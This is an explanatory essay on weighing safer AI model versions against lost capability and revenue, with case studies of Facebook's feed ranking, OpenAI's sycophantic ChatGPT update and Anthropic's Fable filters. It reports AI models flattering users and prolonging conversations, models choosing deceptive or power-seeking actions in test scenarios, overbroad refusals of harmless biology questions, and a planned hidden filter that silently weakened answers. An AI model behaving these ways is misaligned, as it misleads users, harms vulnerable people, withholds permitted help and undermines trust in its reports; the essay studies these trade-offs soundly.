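# Deciding When a Safer AI Model Is Good Enough to Deploy

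## The choice between a full version and a safer version

An AI developer can usually release the same model in more than one form. It can vary the amount of safety training, choose whether to filter certain topics, and sell to everyone or only to customers it has vetted. The less risky forms tend to solve somewhat fewer problems, refuse some harmless requests, or earn less money. Someone has to decide whether that loss is acceptable, and by what standard. Medicine, law and engineering have developed standards for this kind of choice, but there is no settled standard for AI models.

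The *full version* of a model is more capable or brings in more revenue, but carries more risk. The *safer version* is the same model after a change to its training, data, filters, access limits or design that lowers the risk.

Two small research models from *Alignment Pretraining* illustrate this choice. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch, varying only the material about AI in the training text. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another learned from the same text plus about 1% of synthetic documents (invented news articles, stories and research papers) in which an AI system in a high-stakes situation does the right thing. Both then went through identical further training as assistants. The researchers tested them on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning deceptive, power-seeking or otherwise contrary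 to the developers' intentions. Under a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the safer model 9%. The safer model averaged 45% on seven standard capability tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model.

The safer version makes far fewer bad choices but averages four points lower on the tests. Tice and colleagues consider this a small loss and see no obvious reason to forgo the method because of it. They may well be right, but nobody had decided beforehand how large a loss would be too large. The loss also varied between tests. Scores for following instructions did not change, while scores on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%, and a user who needed that kind of reasoning would find the loss harder to accept. The group could not afford to repeat the training runs, so some of the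 gap may be due to chance.

### "Is it safe?" and "is it good enough?"

A developer can judge whether a model is safe by checking one version against a limit, without comparing it to a second version. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure in established risk management. An organisation sets its risk criteria, estimates the risk, and releases the product if the risk meets the criteria. If it does not, the organisation adds protections and estimates the risk again. AI companies mostly use a cruder form of this procedure, the capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop the release.

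Whether the safer version is good enough depends on how useful it is. Judging that requires some idea of the job the model has to do, and usually a comparison with the full version.

A model can be unsafe and still be safer than the one it would replace. A model that picks the misaligned action in 9% of scenarios is not safe by any obvious standard, and nobody should put it in charge of a bank's payments, but it could still be a good replacement for one that does so in 34%. In practice, it matters more when both versions fall under the developer's limit. Asking only whether each version is safe then gives no reason to prefer either, even if the safer one would remove most of the remaining risk with almost no downside. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies in other safety-critical industries frequently have to show, before deployment, that they could not reasonably have reduced the risk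 any further. To show that, a company has to consider the safer version it did not choose.

### How developers make a safer version

There are five common ways, and developers often combine them.

- Safety training teaches a finished model better behaviour from demonstrations or ratings, which come from people or from other AI systems. Tice and colleagues moved part of this work earlier, into the text from which the model first learns. The typical loss is a few points on general tests, along with some refusals of requests that were harmless.
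- Developers can remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The loss is the target field itself, including its legitimate uses, and sometimes a little of the fields next to it.
- A filter is a separate system that checks requests or answers. It either blocks a flagged request or passes it to a less capable model, an arrangement known as *fallback*. Its cost lies mainly in false positives, the harmless requests that it blocks or diverts. When the AI company Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, some of them harmless.
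- Under limited access, only vetted customers get the full version. The model loses nothing, but the developer loses sales and everyone outside the programme loses the use of it. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are a real pair of this kind, one underlying model with strong filters for the public and looser ones for approved organisations, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) sets out.
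- A developer can also give the model a less engaging personality. Training on human approval tends to produce sycophancy, according to Ziosi and colleagues: the model panders to users at the expense of the truth. Users rewarded that behaviour in the first place, so a developer who trains it out should expect to lose some approval, and perhaps some use and revenue with it.

The evidence on data removal is unusually clean because researchers can train two models that differ only in their training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models (up to 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) were too small to have any dangerous skills. After filtering, the largest models scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. On medical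 text, the best filtered model did no better than an unfiltered model would with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Multiple-choice scores in other subjects, including biology, did not noticeably drop. However, filtering made the models worse at predicting the text of biology papers, which is a finer measure. This decline was smaller when the researchers removed individual tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole documents.

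That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove knowledge of bioweapons and keep the rest. But the method also removes knowledge that some users need. A model that can no longer answer medical questions is of little use to a doctor, and one without knowledge of virology would be of little use to a vaccine researcher, however well it did on everything else.

These methods also differ in how long their benefit lasts. Safety engineers prefer a protection built into the product to a guard added afterwards, and a guard to a warning label, because guards fail and people ignore labels. Something similar seems to hold for AI. Attackers who have a model's parameters can often undo its safety training with a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models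 of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training designed to restore the knowledge, more than ten times as many as models protected by the other methods. But they could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if a model had a search tool. A safety benefit measured on a model in isolation can therefore shrink once customers connect it to the internet.

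A developer can revise a filter without changing the underlying model, but restoring a field of knowledge that was left out of the training data takes more training and possibly a new model. A two-point loss in performance is therefore more serious if the developer can't reverse it quickly.

### Cost, gain and two kinds of test

The *safety cost* is what the safer version loses in capability, usefulness, speed or revenue. Researchers also call it the "safety tax" or "alignment tax", and Tice and colleagues include in it the difficulty of fitting a new technique into an existing training process. The *safety gain* is the reduction in expected harm, which depends on how often things go wrong and how badly. The fall from 34% to 9% is a change in answers to multiple-choice scenarios, so it is not itself a safety gain. How much harm it would prevent depends on where people use the model and what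 they allow it to do.

An *adequacy test* is a test of whether the safer version does the job well enough. It needs a *margin*: the largest loss, fixed in advance, that still counts as good enough. With a margin of three points, a loss of two points passes and a loss of four fails. Fixing the margin in advance matters because anyone who has already seen the result can draw the line on whichever side of it they like. (The "safety margin" in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a different thing, an allowance for error in estimates of risk.)

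In a *necessity test*, the decider starts from the full version and asks whether its added risk is needed, given the less harmful options available. The answer therefore depends on which options are considered. Tice and colleagues also made a version that received the synthetic documents only in the last 1% of its initial training. It averaged 47% on the capability tests, a loss of two points instead of four. In their comparison of different timings, it selected the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the version that had such documents throughout. Someone who defends the ordinary model because losing four points is too much would still have to explain why the version that loses two is unacceptable.

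The side with the *burden of proof* must persuade the decider with evidence, and loses if the evidence falls short. An adequacy test usually treats the full version as the default, so those who favor the safer version must show that it is an adequate replacement. The burden usually shifts under a necessity test, where the safer version is the default and those who favor the full version must justify its extra risk.

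The choice between the adequacy test and the necessity test may make little difference when the evidence is good, but often it isn't. Suppose a developer has run one comparison and cannot tell whether the safer version loses one point or six, when the largest acceptable loss is three. Under the adequacy test, the developer releases the full version because nobody has shown that the loss is small enough, which gives advocates of the safer version a reason to pay for a better experiment. Under the necessity test, the developer releases the safer version because nobody has shown that the extra risk brings much benefit, and it is advocates of the full version who need the better experiment.

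However, both versions can pass their tests, or both can fail. Both pass if the safer version is good enough for nearly all customers but a few, such as a hospital laboratory, have a need that justifies the risk of the full version. The developer can then release both and restrict access to the full version. Both fail if the safer version is too weak for the job and the full version is too risky to justify.

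"Full" is also a relative term. Claude Mythos is the less restricted of Anthropic's two products, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. A developer will find a larger safety gain if it compares its product with a version it would never sell than if it compares two cautious versions. The comparison therefore needs to be between versions that the developer might realistically release.

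### A worked example

Developers rarely publish the risk and revenue of two versions side by side, so this example uses invented figures. A company has two versions of a model and must choose which to sell for the coming year. Its customers' contracts require the model to solve at least 75% of a fixed set of test tasks.

| | Full version | Safer version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks solved | 80.0% | 78.5% | 1.5 points fewer |
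| Yearly revenue | $1,000m | $970m | $30m less |
| Serious incidents per year | 4 | 1 | 3 fewer |
| Harm per incident | $8m | $8m | none |

Two quantities follow from the table:

Yearly revenue loss = $1,000m − $970m = $30m

Yearly harm avoided = (4 − 1) × $8m = $24m

The example is simplified. The company's owners would probably lose less than the $30m of lost revenue, because a company that sells less also spends less on computing. The incident counts are more doubtful. They are long-run averages, which an airline or an insurer can estimate from decades of records, but some of the worst risks from advanced AI have little or no history to draw on, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. Pricing an incident at $8m also assumes that money can stand for the harm, which is easier to accept for a stolen database than for a death.

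The $30m and the $24m also fall on different people. The company bears the revenue loss, while outsiders bear most of the harm. If a criminal uses the model to break into a clinic's records, the patients suffer, though they may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. Some of the harm returns to the company through lawsuits and lost reputation, but how much depends on the law and on whether anyone traces the incident to the model.

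Customers bear part of the burden too, since they receive the version that solves 1.5 points fewer tasks. Filters can spread that burden very unevenly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Biology students were affected far more than programmers until an update in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

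A company that counted only its own money would include all $30m of lost revenue, but only the part of the $24m in harm that it bore through claims and lost business. An official who counted everyone's money would include both figures in full, but would still have to decide whether a dollar of lost revenue matters as much as a dollar of harm to someone outside the company.

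## Three companies that weighed a safer version against use and revenue

Facebook, OpenAI and Anthropic have each faced a choice like this, with far less complete figures than those in the worked example. None of them published a standard beforehand, but reporters and the companies have since described the decisions in enough detail to work out roughly what standard each one applied.

### Facebook's news feed, 2020

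An algorithm decides the order of posts in Facebook's news feed, so a change to the ranking alters what more than two billion people see. By late 2020 the company had asked users in surveys whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and used it to move those posts down the feed. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported the results in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, based on an internal summary and interviews with employees.

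As the team wanted, the new ranking reduced the objectionable content people saw, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company calls each visit a session, and executives watched the number of sessions closely. The summary described the results as good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and gave the decrease as the reason for trying something else. In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

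Roose and colleagues do not name the person who approved it or give a figure for either effect, so sessions may have fallen by a tenth of a percent or by several percent. It is still fairly clear that Facebook would accept a safer ranking as long as visits did not drop. In the previous section's terms, this is an adequacy test with a margin of zero or, strictly, a margin of whatever drop the experiment was too small to detect.

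With a margin of zero, the size of the safety gain doesn't affect the decision. A ranking that removed a twentieth of the bad posts without reducing visits would pass, while one that removed half of them would fail if visits fell at all. The rule also treats every visit as worth having. Users had rated these posts as bad for the world, yet they came back less often when they saw fewer of them. They may have missed something they valued, since people enjoy things they would not defend, or the posts may have drawn them back without doing them any good. A count of sessions doesn't show which explanation is right, and a company that sells advertising earns money either way.

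Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne disputed this account. He said that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who had spoken to the reporters had no authority over such decisions. That may be true in general, but the team wrote its summary for colleagues, not the press, and there is no other drawback in the passage that Roose and colleagues quote.

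A safer feed faced obstacles besides lost visits. According to two people familiar with the discussions, policy executives vetoed a tool that would have told users when they had interacted with false news, because they feared that most of the notices would go to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the tool had simply worked less well than hoped.

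Facebook did once accept a risk to usage. Days after the November 2020 presidential election, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. This made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, although nobody knew how it would affect the time people spent on the site. Rosen said that Facebook had always meant it to be temporary. The company was willing to risk lower usage for a few weeks in an emergency, but apparently not permanently.

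### OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT, 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which small groups of users receive different versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH. They were also more likely to return to it each day.

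HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought something was off because HH pushed too hard to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI could have held the update back and kept ChatGPT on GG, the version from late March, but it released HH to everyone by 25 April.

A week later OpenAI gave its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The two accounts mostly agree but differ on how clear the warning was. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both may be right, if the discussion in the channel never reached the formal review. The release process included no test for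 sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the people who had tried it liked it. OpenAI says this was the wrong call but doesn't name who made it. In effect, the testers had to prove that the update should be withheld, with only their impressions to set against the numbers in favor of launching.

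The A/B test numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because the training and the test both relied on users' approval. During training, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and learns to give answers that score higher. For this update, the engineers had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will also do better in a test of what people like. Recruiting more users would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias.

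The number of users who return each day has a similar weakness as a measure of quality. In late 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This does not prove that heavy use is harmful, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But the version people return to most could still be the worst one for some of them, and a company that chooses by daily return could end up deploying it.

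HH lasted a weekend. Users complained immediately. One had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and got a reply saying the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday.

That version was GG, which OpenAI described as having "more balanced responses". This was presumably true compared with HH, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back to a version before GG because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding that the company did not want to lose.

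This second decision seems harder to defend than the first, because the chief executive had already acknowledged the defect in public when the managers settled on GG, whereas before the release of HH they had a vague warning from a few testers. In OpenAI's defence, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and an older model would have given many of them worse answers. OpenAI has not published the size of the gains, or how much less sycophantic the older model was, so outsiders cannot check whether the trade-off was reasonable. The company was also choosing between finished versions, and the version that was better at maths was also the more flattering one. Separating the two traits took more training, and a safer default model, GPT-5, did not arrive until August.

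The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, and several families have sued. It is hard to know how much harm the delay caused, because nobody can say how many of these crises would have happened with a different version. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people, most of whom may well have been ill already.

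The same figure helps explain why ordinary product tests miss this kind of harm. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven people from that group. If a more flattering version pushed one in a hundred of them into a crisis, the test would almost certainly record no crises, but there would be 5,600 across the whole user base. The extra satisfaction of the other 9,993 users in the test would be easy to measure.

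After the HH episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This policy would have stopped HH, but it doesn't settle how much popularity the company should give up for a safer personality, a question that soon arose with GPT-5.

GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

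Many users disliked the new model because they found it colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* (2025) describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI had also removed the older models without warning, which disrupted the way people worked, and some users suspected that the company was sending their questions to cheaper models. Three days after the launch, Altman called GPT-4o's sudden removal a mistake and announced its return, which made the less safe model available again alongside its replacement.

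In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees, citing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. The goals in an attached memo included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers could now choose its personality.

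The memo shows that OpenAI had a number for the growth it wanted back, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no matching number for how much distress it would tolerate in return. The memo does not show that making the model safer lost OpenAI 5% of its users, because rivals were improving at the same time and part of the anger in August was about losing a choice of models. Letting users pick a warmer personality is reasonable for most of them, but the people most at risk from constant validation may also be the most likely to choose it.

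### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, 2026

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release one to the general public until June. From April, it let a small group of organisations that defend important software use a preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The company worried that criminals would use the models to break into computer systems, and it wanted stronger safeguards first. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). He was answering a critic by listing safety decisions that had set the company back, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Still, four months is a long time in this industry, and Anthropic had customers who would have paid for the model.

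By June Anthropic considered its safeguards against hacking strong enough. Testers in an outside bounty programme had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards on any request), although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic also judged that the model could help people make known biological or chemical weapons. It concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help a well-resourced attacker.

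Until then Anthropic had blocked only a narrow range of questions about bioweapons, and it no longer thought that was enough. It launched Fable 5 at once with the near-total block on biology described earlier, rather than use the old filter or wait for a more precise one, and passed the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told reporters that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic later explained that waiting for better filters would have delayed the model for everyone by "weeks or months".

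That estimate seems about right. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and announced the narrower biology filter on 7 August, 59 days later. A US government order took the model offline for part of that time. So the choice was between leaving all users without Fable for eight or nine weeks and leaving some of them unable to use it for biology for the same period.

The biologists lost a great deal compared with the unfiltered model, but very little compared with the day before the launch, because Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model until then, still answered their questions. Anthropic made a similar argument when it called fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The filter was also clumsy. *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) reports that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that Fable flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity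 risk. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

An anonymous biologist made the fullest case against the filter in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* (2026). The biologist argues that all technology has harmful uses, so anyone who wants strong regulation must first show that this one is unusually dangerous. In the biologist's view, Anthropic has not shown this in a way that others can check, because it does not publish the contents of its tests for biological risk. The biologist therefore examined a biology benchmark that the company had released, and reports finding several errors within an hour. For example, one question is about which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes are those of a mouse. The biologist concludes that if Anthropic's public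 work is careless, there is little reason to trust the private work that justifies the filters.

The complaint about secrecy is fair. A company that restricts a whole science based on its own tests should let competent reviewers inspect them. They could do so in confidence, since publishing the tests in full could help an attacker. The inference from the benchmark is weaker. By the essay's own account, the biologist had not verified every point, and errors in a test of data analysis are little evidence of whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

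The underlying disagreement is about timing. The biologist expects abilities to grow gradually, which would leave time to respond once real dangers appear. If so, an overly broad filter wastes months of useful research. Anthropic worries that the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe, in which case waiting for proof could be a terrible mistake. The eight weeks of blocked questions do not settle the disagreement, because an attack that the filter prevented would not be publicly visible.

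For the August revision, Anthropic staff rewrote the rules for what the filter should allow, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the filter. It stopped blocking most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Anthropic reports that the new version still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for either legitimate or harmful purposes. If so, the great majority of the blocking at launch protected nobody and happened because the filter could not yet distinguish students from attackers. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional researchers gained much less than students and patients did.

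Anthropic handled requests about building advanced AI systems differently, and that went badly. The original system card for Fable 5, a 319-page safety document, described a filter that users would not see. When someone asked for help developing a frontier language model, the system would make Fable's answer less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, rather than refuse or switch to an older model. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the passage, including the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. He objected to "a model that silently corrupts its replies".

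The protest spread quickly among researchers, and Anthropic changed the policy the day after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation. People can probe a filter they can see, so a visible filter has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower, with fewer false positives and an earlier launch. Anthropic now called its choice of a hidden filter "the wrong tradeoff", and requests of this kind began to fall back openly to Opus 4.8.

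On average, the hidden filter would have disrupted use much less than the visible fallback, affecting only three requests in 10,000. But a user who sees a fallback can rephrase the question or try another company's model, while a user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it. The hidden filter also gave AI researchers reason to doubt any disappointing answer, even one it hadn't changed, and a count of blocked requests doesn't measure that loss of trust.

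Anthropic's motives were mixed here as well. It feared that rivals would build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, although it admitted it was unsure how severe that risk was. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also said its terms of service already forbade customers from using the model to create competing systems, and that it wanted to preserve an American lead in chips and software. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, replied that a lab worried about runaway progress should stop using its own best model for AI research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic loses customers by blocking biology questions but may benefit from blocking competitors, so the claim that safety requires the second block deserves more scrutiny.

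Later versions have narrowed the filters further, but not removed them. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (2026) announced that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interruptions from the filter against hacking. This was partly because the filter had become more precise and partly because Anthropic now allowed Fable to look for weaknesses in software, though not to write attacks that exploit them. Fable's filters still triggered more often than those on the less capable Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would keep blocking some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution". Biologists doing professional research could apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.1, at first only through a small programme run with the US government. By November, Anthropic had expanded both this programme and the one for cybersecurity.

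According to Constantin, Amodei has said that biologists joke about the safeguards and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point. Anthropic has not published how much revenue it gave up.

### Comparing the three standards

Each company had something it would not give up. Facebook would not give up visits, so it accepted safety changes only as far as they did not reduce them. In April, OpenAI would not give up a measured improvement, and only another measurement could have changed its decision. Anthropic set a limit on the risk of catastrophe and accepted a less useful model to stay within it, but by June it was unwilling to delay the launch much further.

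These standards lead to different choices in the worked example, where the safer version earns $30m less and prevents three incidents a year. Under its rule, Facebook would reject that version because revenue falls, whether the avoided harm was worth $24m or $240m. The company would look for a weaker change that prevented perhaps one incident without reducing revenue.

Under the rule that OpenAI applied to HH, the decision depends on where the incident counts came from, even though the harm is the same either way. The full version leads on tasks solved and revenue, which are both easy to measure. The incident counts might outweigh that lead if they came from a test that could block a release. If they were a hunch from a few experienced employees, the full version would go on sale.

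Anthropic's rule does not give a clear answer, because four incidents at $8m each are serious but not catastrophic. Its practice suggests that, if the incidents came mainly from one kind of request, the company could send those requests to an older model and sell the full version for everything else. Total revenue might fall by less than $30m, but customers who needed the model for those requests would lose nearly all of the benefit.

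The customers in the example need a model that solves 75% of the tasks. Both versions meet that requirement, but none of the three rules includes it. Facebook and OpenAI compared the safer option with the more popular one, and Anthropic compared the risk with a limit. A company that first asked what its users needed the product to do could accept a 1.5-point loss without much argument, if its tests measured the right things.

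## Measuring what a safer version loses and gains

Researchers usually measure safety cost by testing a model before and after safety training and subtracting the second score from the first. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it this way:

Safety cost = Φ(model before) − Φ(model after)

Φ is the score on a fixed set of general-ability tests, so a positive difference means the model got worse. In the worked example, the loss is 80.0 − 78.5 = 1.5 points.

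The measured loss in ability depends heavily on which tests are used. Sun and colleagues gave extra safety training to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 67.3% to 43.3%, while its score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 22.9% to 26.9%. The rise probably means nothing, because both scores are close to the roughly 25% a model would get by guessing among the four answers to each question. The average drop across all six general tests was 6.3 points, which describes neither result well.

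The loss also depends on the starting model. That model was already a finished assistant with some safety training, so the 6.3 points are the loss from adding more.

A safer version can also lose things that no ability test covers. Its answers to harmless requests may become less useful, its safeguards may need extra computing power, and building them may delay the launch. All of these can reduce revenue, and even a short delay can matter. If the company in the worked example had nothing else to sell, holding back the full version for 11 days would cost it about $30m, as much as it would lose by selling the safer version instead for a year.

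### The "safety tax" on reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the usual order of training, in which a developer first teaches the model to reason and then makes it safe. Reasoning training made the model less safe, and safety training then made it worse at reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, of the two safety training datasets compared in the study, the one that made the model safer also did more damage to its other abilities.

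Several groups have since tried to reduce this loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists some of the remedies, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning and using shorter reasoning examples in safety training.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a geometric method. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, and each step follows a gradient, the direction that improves the training goal fastest. Their method also computes gradients for a few general skills. It then removes from the safety step g any part that points along those directions:

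g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general-skill gradients. To a first approximation, a small step along g′ doesn't change those skills, but it doesn't protect skills that the researchers left out. When they protected only truthfulness in a second model, its factual accuracy recovered but it followed instructions slightly worse.

For the Llama model, the results of this method and two simpler ones were as follows.

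| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Resistance to harmful requests | Following instructions | Average loss on six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | none |
| Ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 6.3 |
| With the gradient method | 94.5 | 57.7 | 1.4 |
| Parameters averaged with the original model | 83.3 | 62.1 | 1.1 |
| General examples mixed into the training | 75.7 | 59.2 | 1.3 |

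The gradient method is clearly better than the two below it, since it loses about as much ability and keeps far more of the resistance. But all three lose some of the safety that ordinary training achieved. They therefore preserve ability partly by giving up safety, and a fair comparison would hold the level of safety fixed. The gradient method also lengthens training, in one comparison from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

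*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reports that a related method eliminates the loss of reasoning in models of up to 671 billion parameters. It defines this loss, or tax, as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if performance rises. That is reasonable for one large test, but counting gains as zero biases the average upward when there are several tests. If one score rises by four points and another falls by four, the average drop is zero, but this definition gives an average tax of two points.

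### Refusals and computing

Filters don't change the model's abilities, but they can refuse harmless requests and require more computing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples that a language model generated from written rules about what to allow. An early prototype resisted attacks but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing. The improved version used 23.7% more computing than using no filters and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic measured the refusals on 5,000 real conversations, so the increase was about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

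Even so, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the next generation, acknowledges that these drawbacks limited the use of the system. Anthropic's engineers first tried a filter that read each answer together with the question. It cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. They then put a check in front of it that needs very little computing because it reuses calculations the model has already made. This check can be oversensitive because it sends suspicious exchanges to a better filter instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1% and refusals of harmless requests at 0.05% over a month of real use.

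Those refusal rates are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about anything near the filtered topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first-generation filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a standard exam set and 26% of those from GPQA. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink.

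Models that are similarly cautious about dangerous requests can also differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models refused to engage with toxin sequences and harmless biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. Refusing a toxin isn't the same as recognising it, but a biologist would still much prefer Opus.

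### Fable 5 with and without its fallback

The most striking published loss comes from independent tests of Claude Fable 5 by the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports scores of 93.18%, which put Fable in second place, and 55.56%, which put it 94th.

The lower score counts every refusal as a wrong answer. For the higher one, Vals AI let the older Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable's filters stopped. The difference of 37.6 points is therefore the share of questions that the filters stopped and Opus then got right. With this fallback, the score was about one point below the 94% that Anthropic reported for the new model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That gap is within the uncertainty of 1.94 points that Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports.

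Which score applies depends on how someone reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to Opus was automatic, but developers who connected their programs to Fable got a refusal unless they had turned fallback on. The 55.56% score fairly describes the results for a developer who had not turned it on and whose users asked graduate-level science questions. It is a poor guide to most people's use, because fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

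But the 5% figure is also an average. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 sessions are about biology, and that all of those sessions and no others trigger the filter. The overall rate is then 3%, but the rate for biology sessions is 100%. This is plausible, since Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, recorded fallback in about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. The overall rate can even fall because frustrated biologists switch to another company's model and their sessions are no longer counted.

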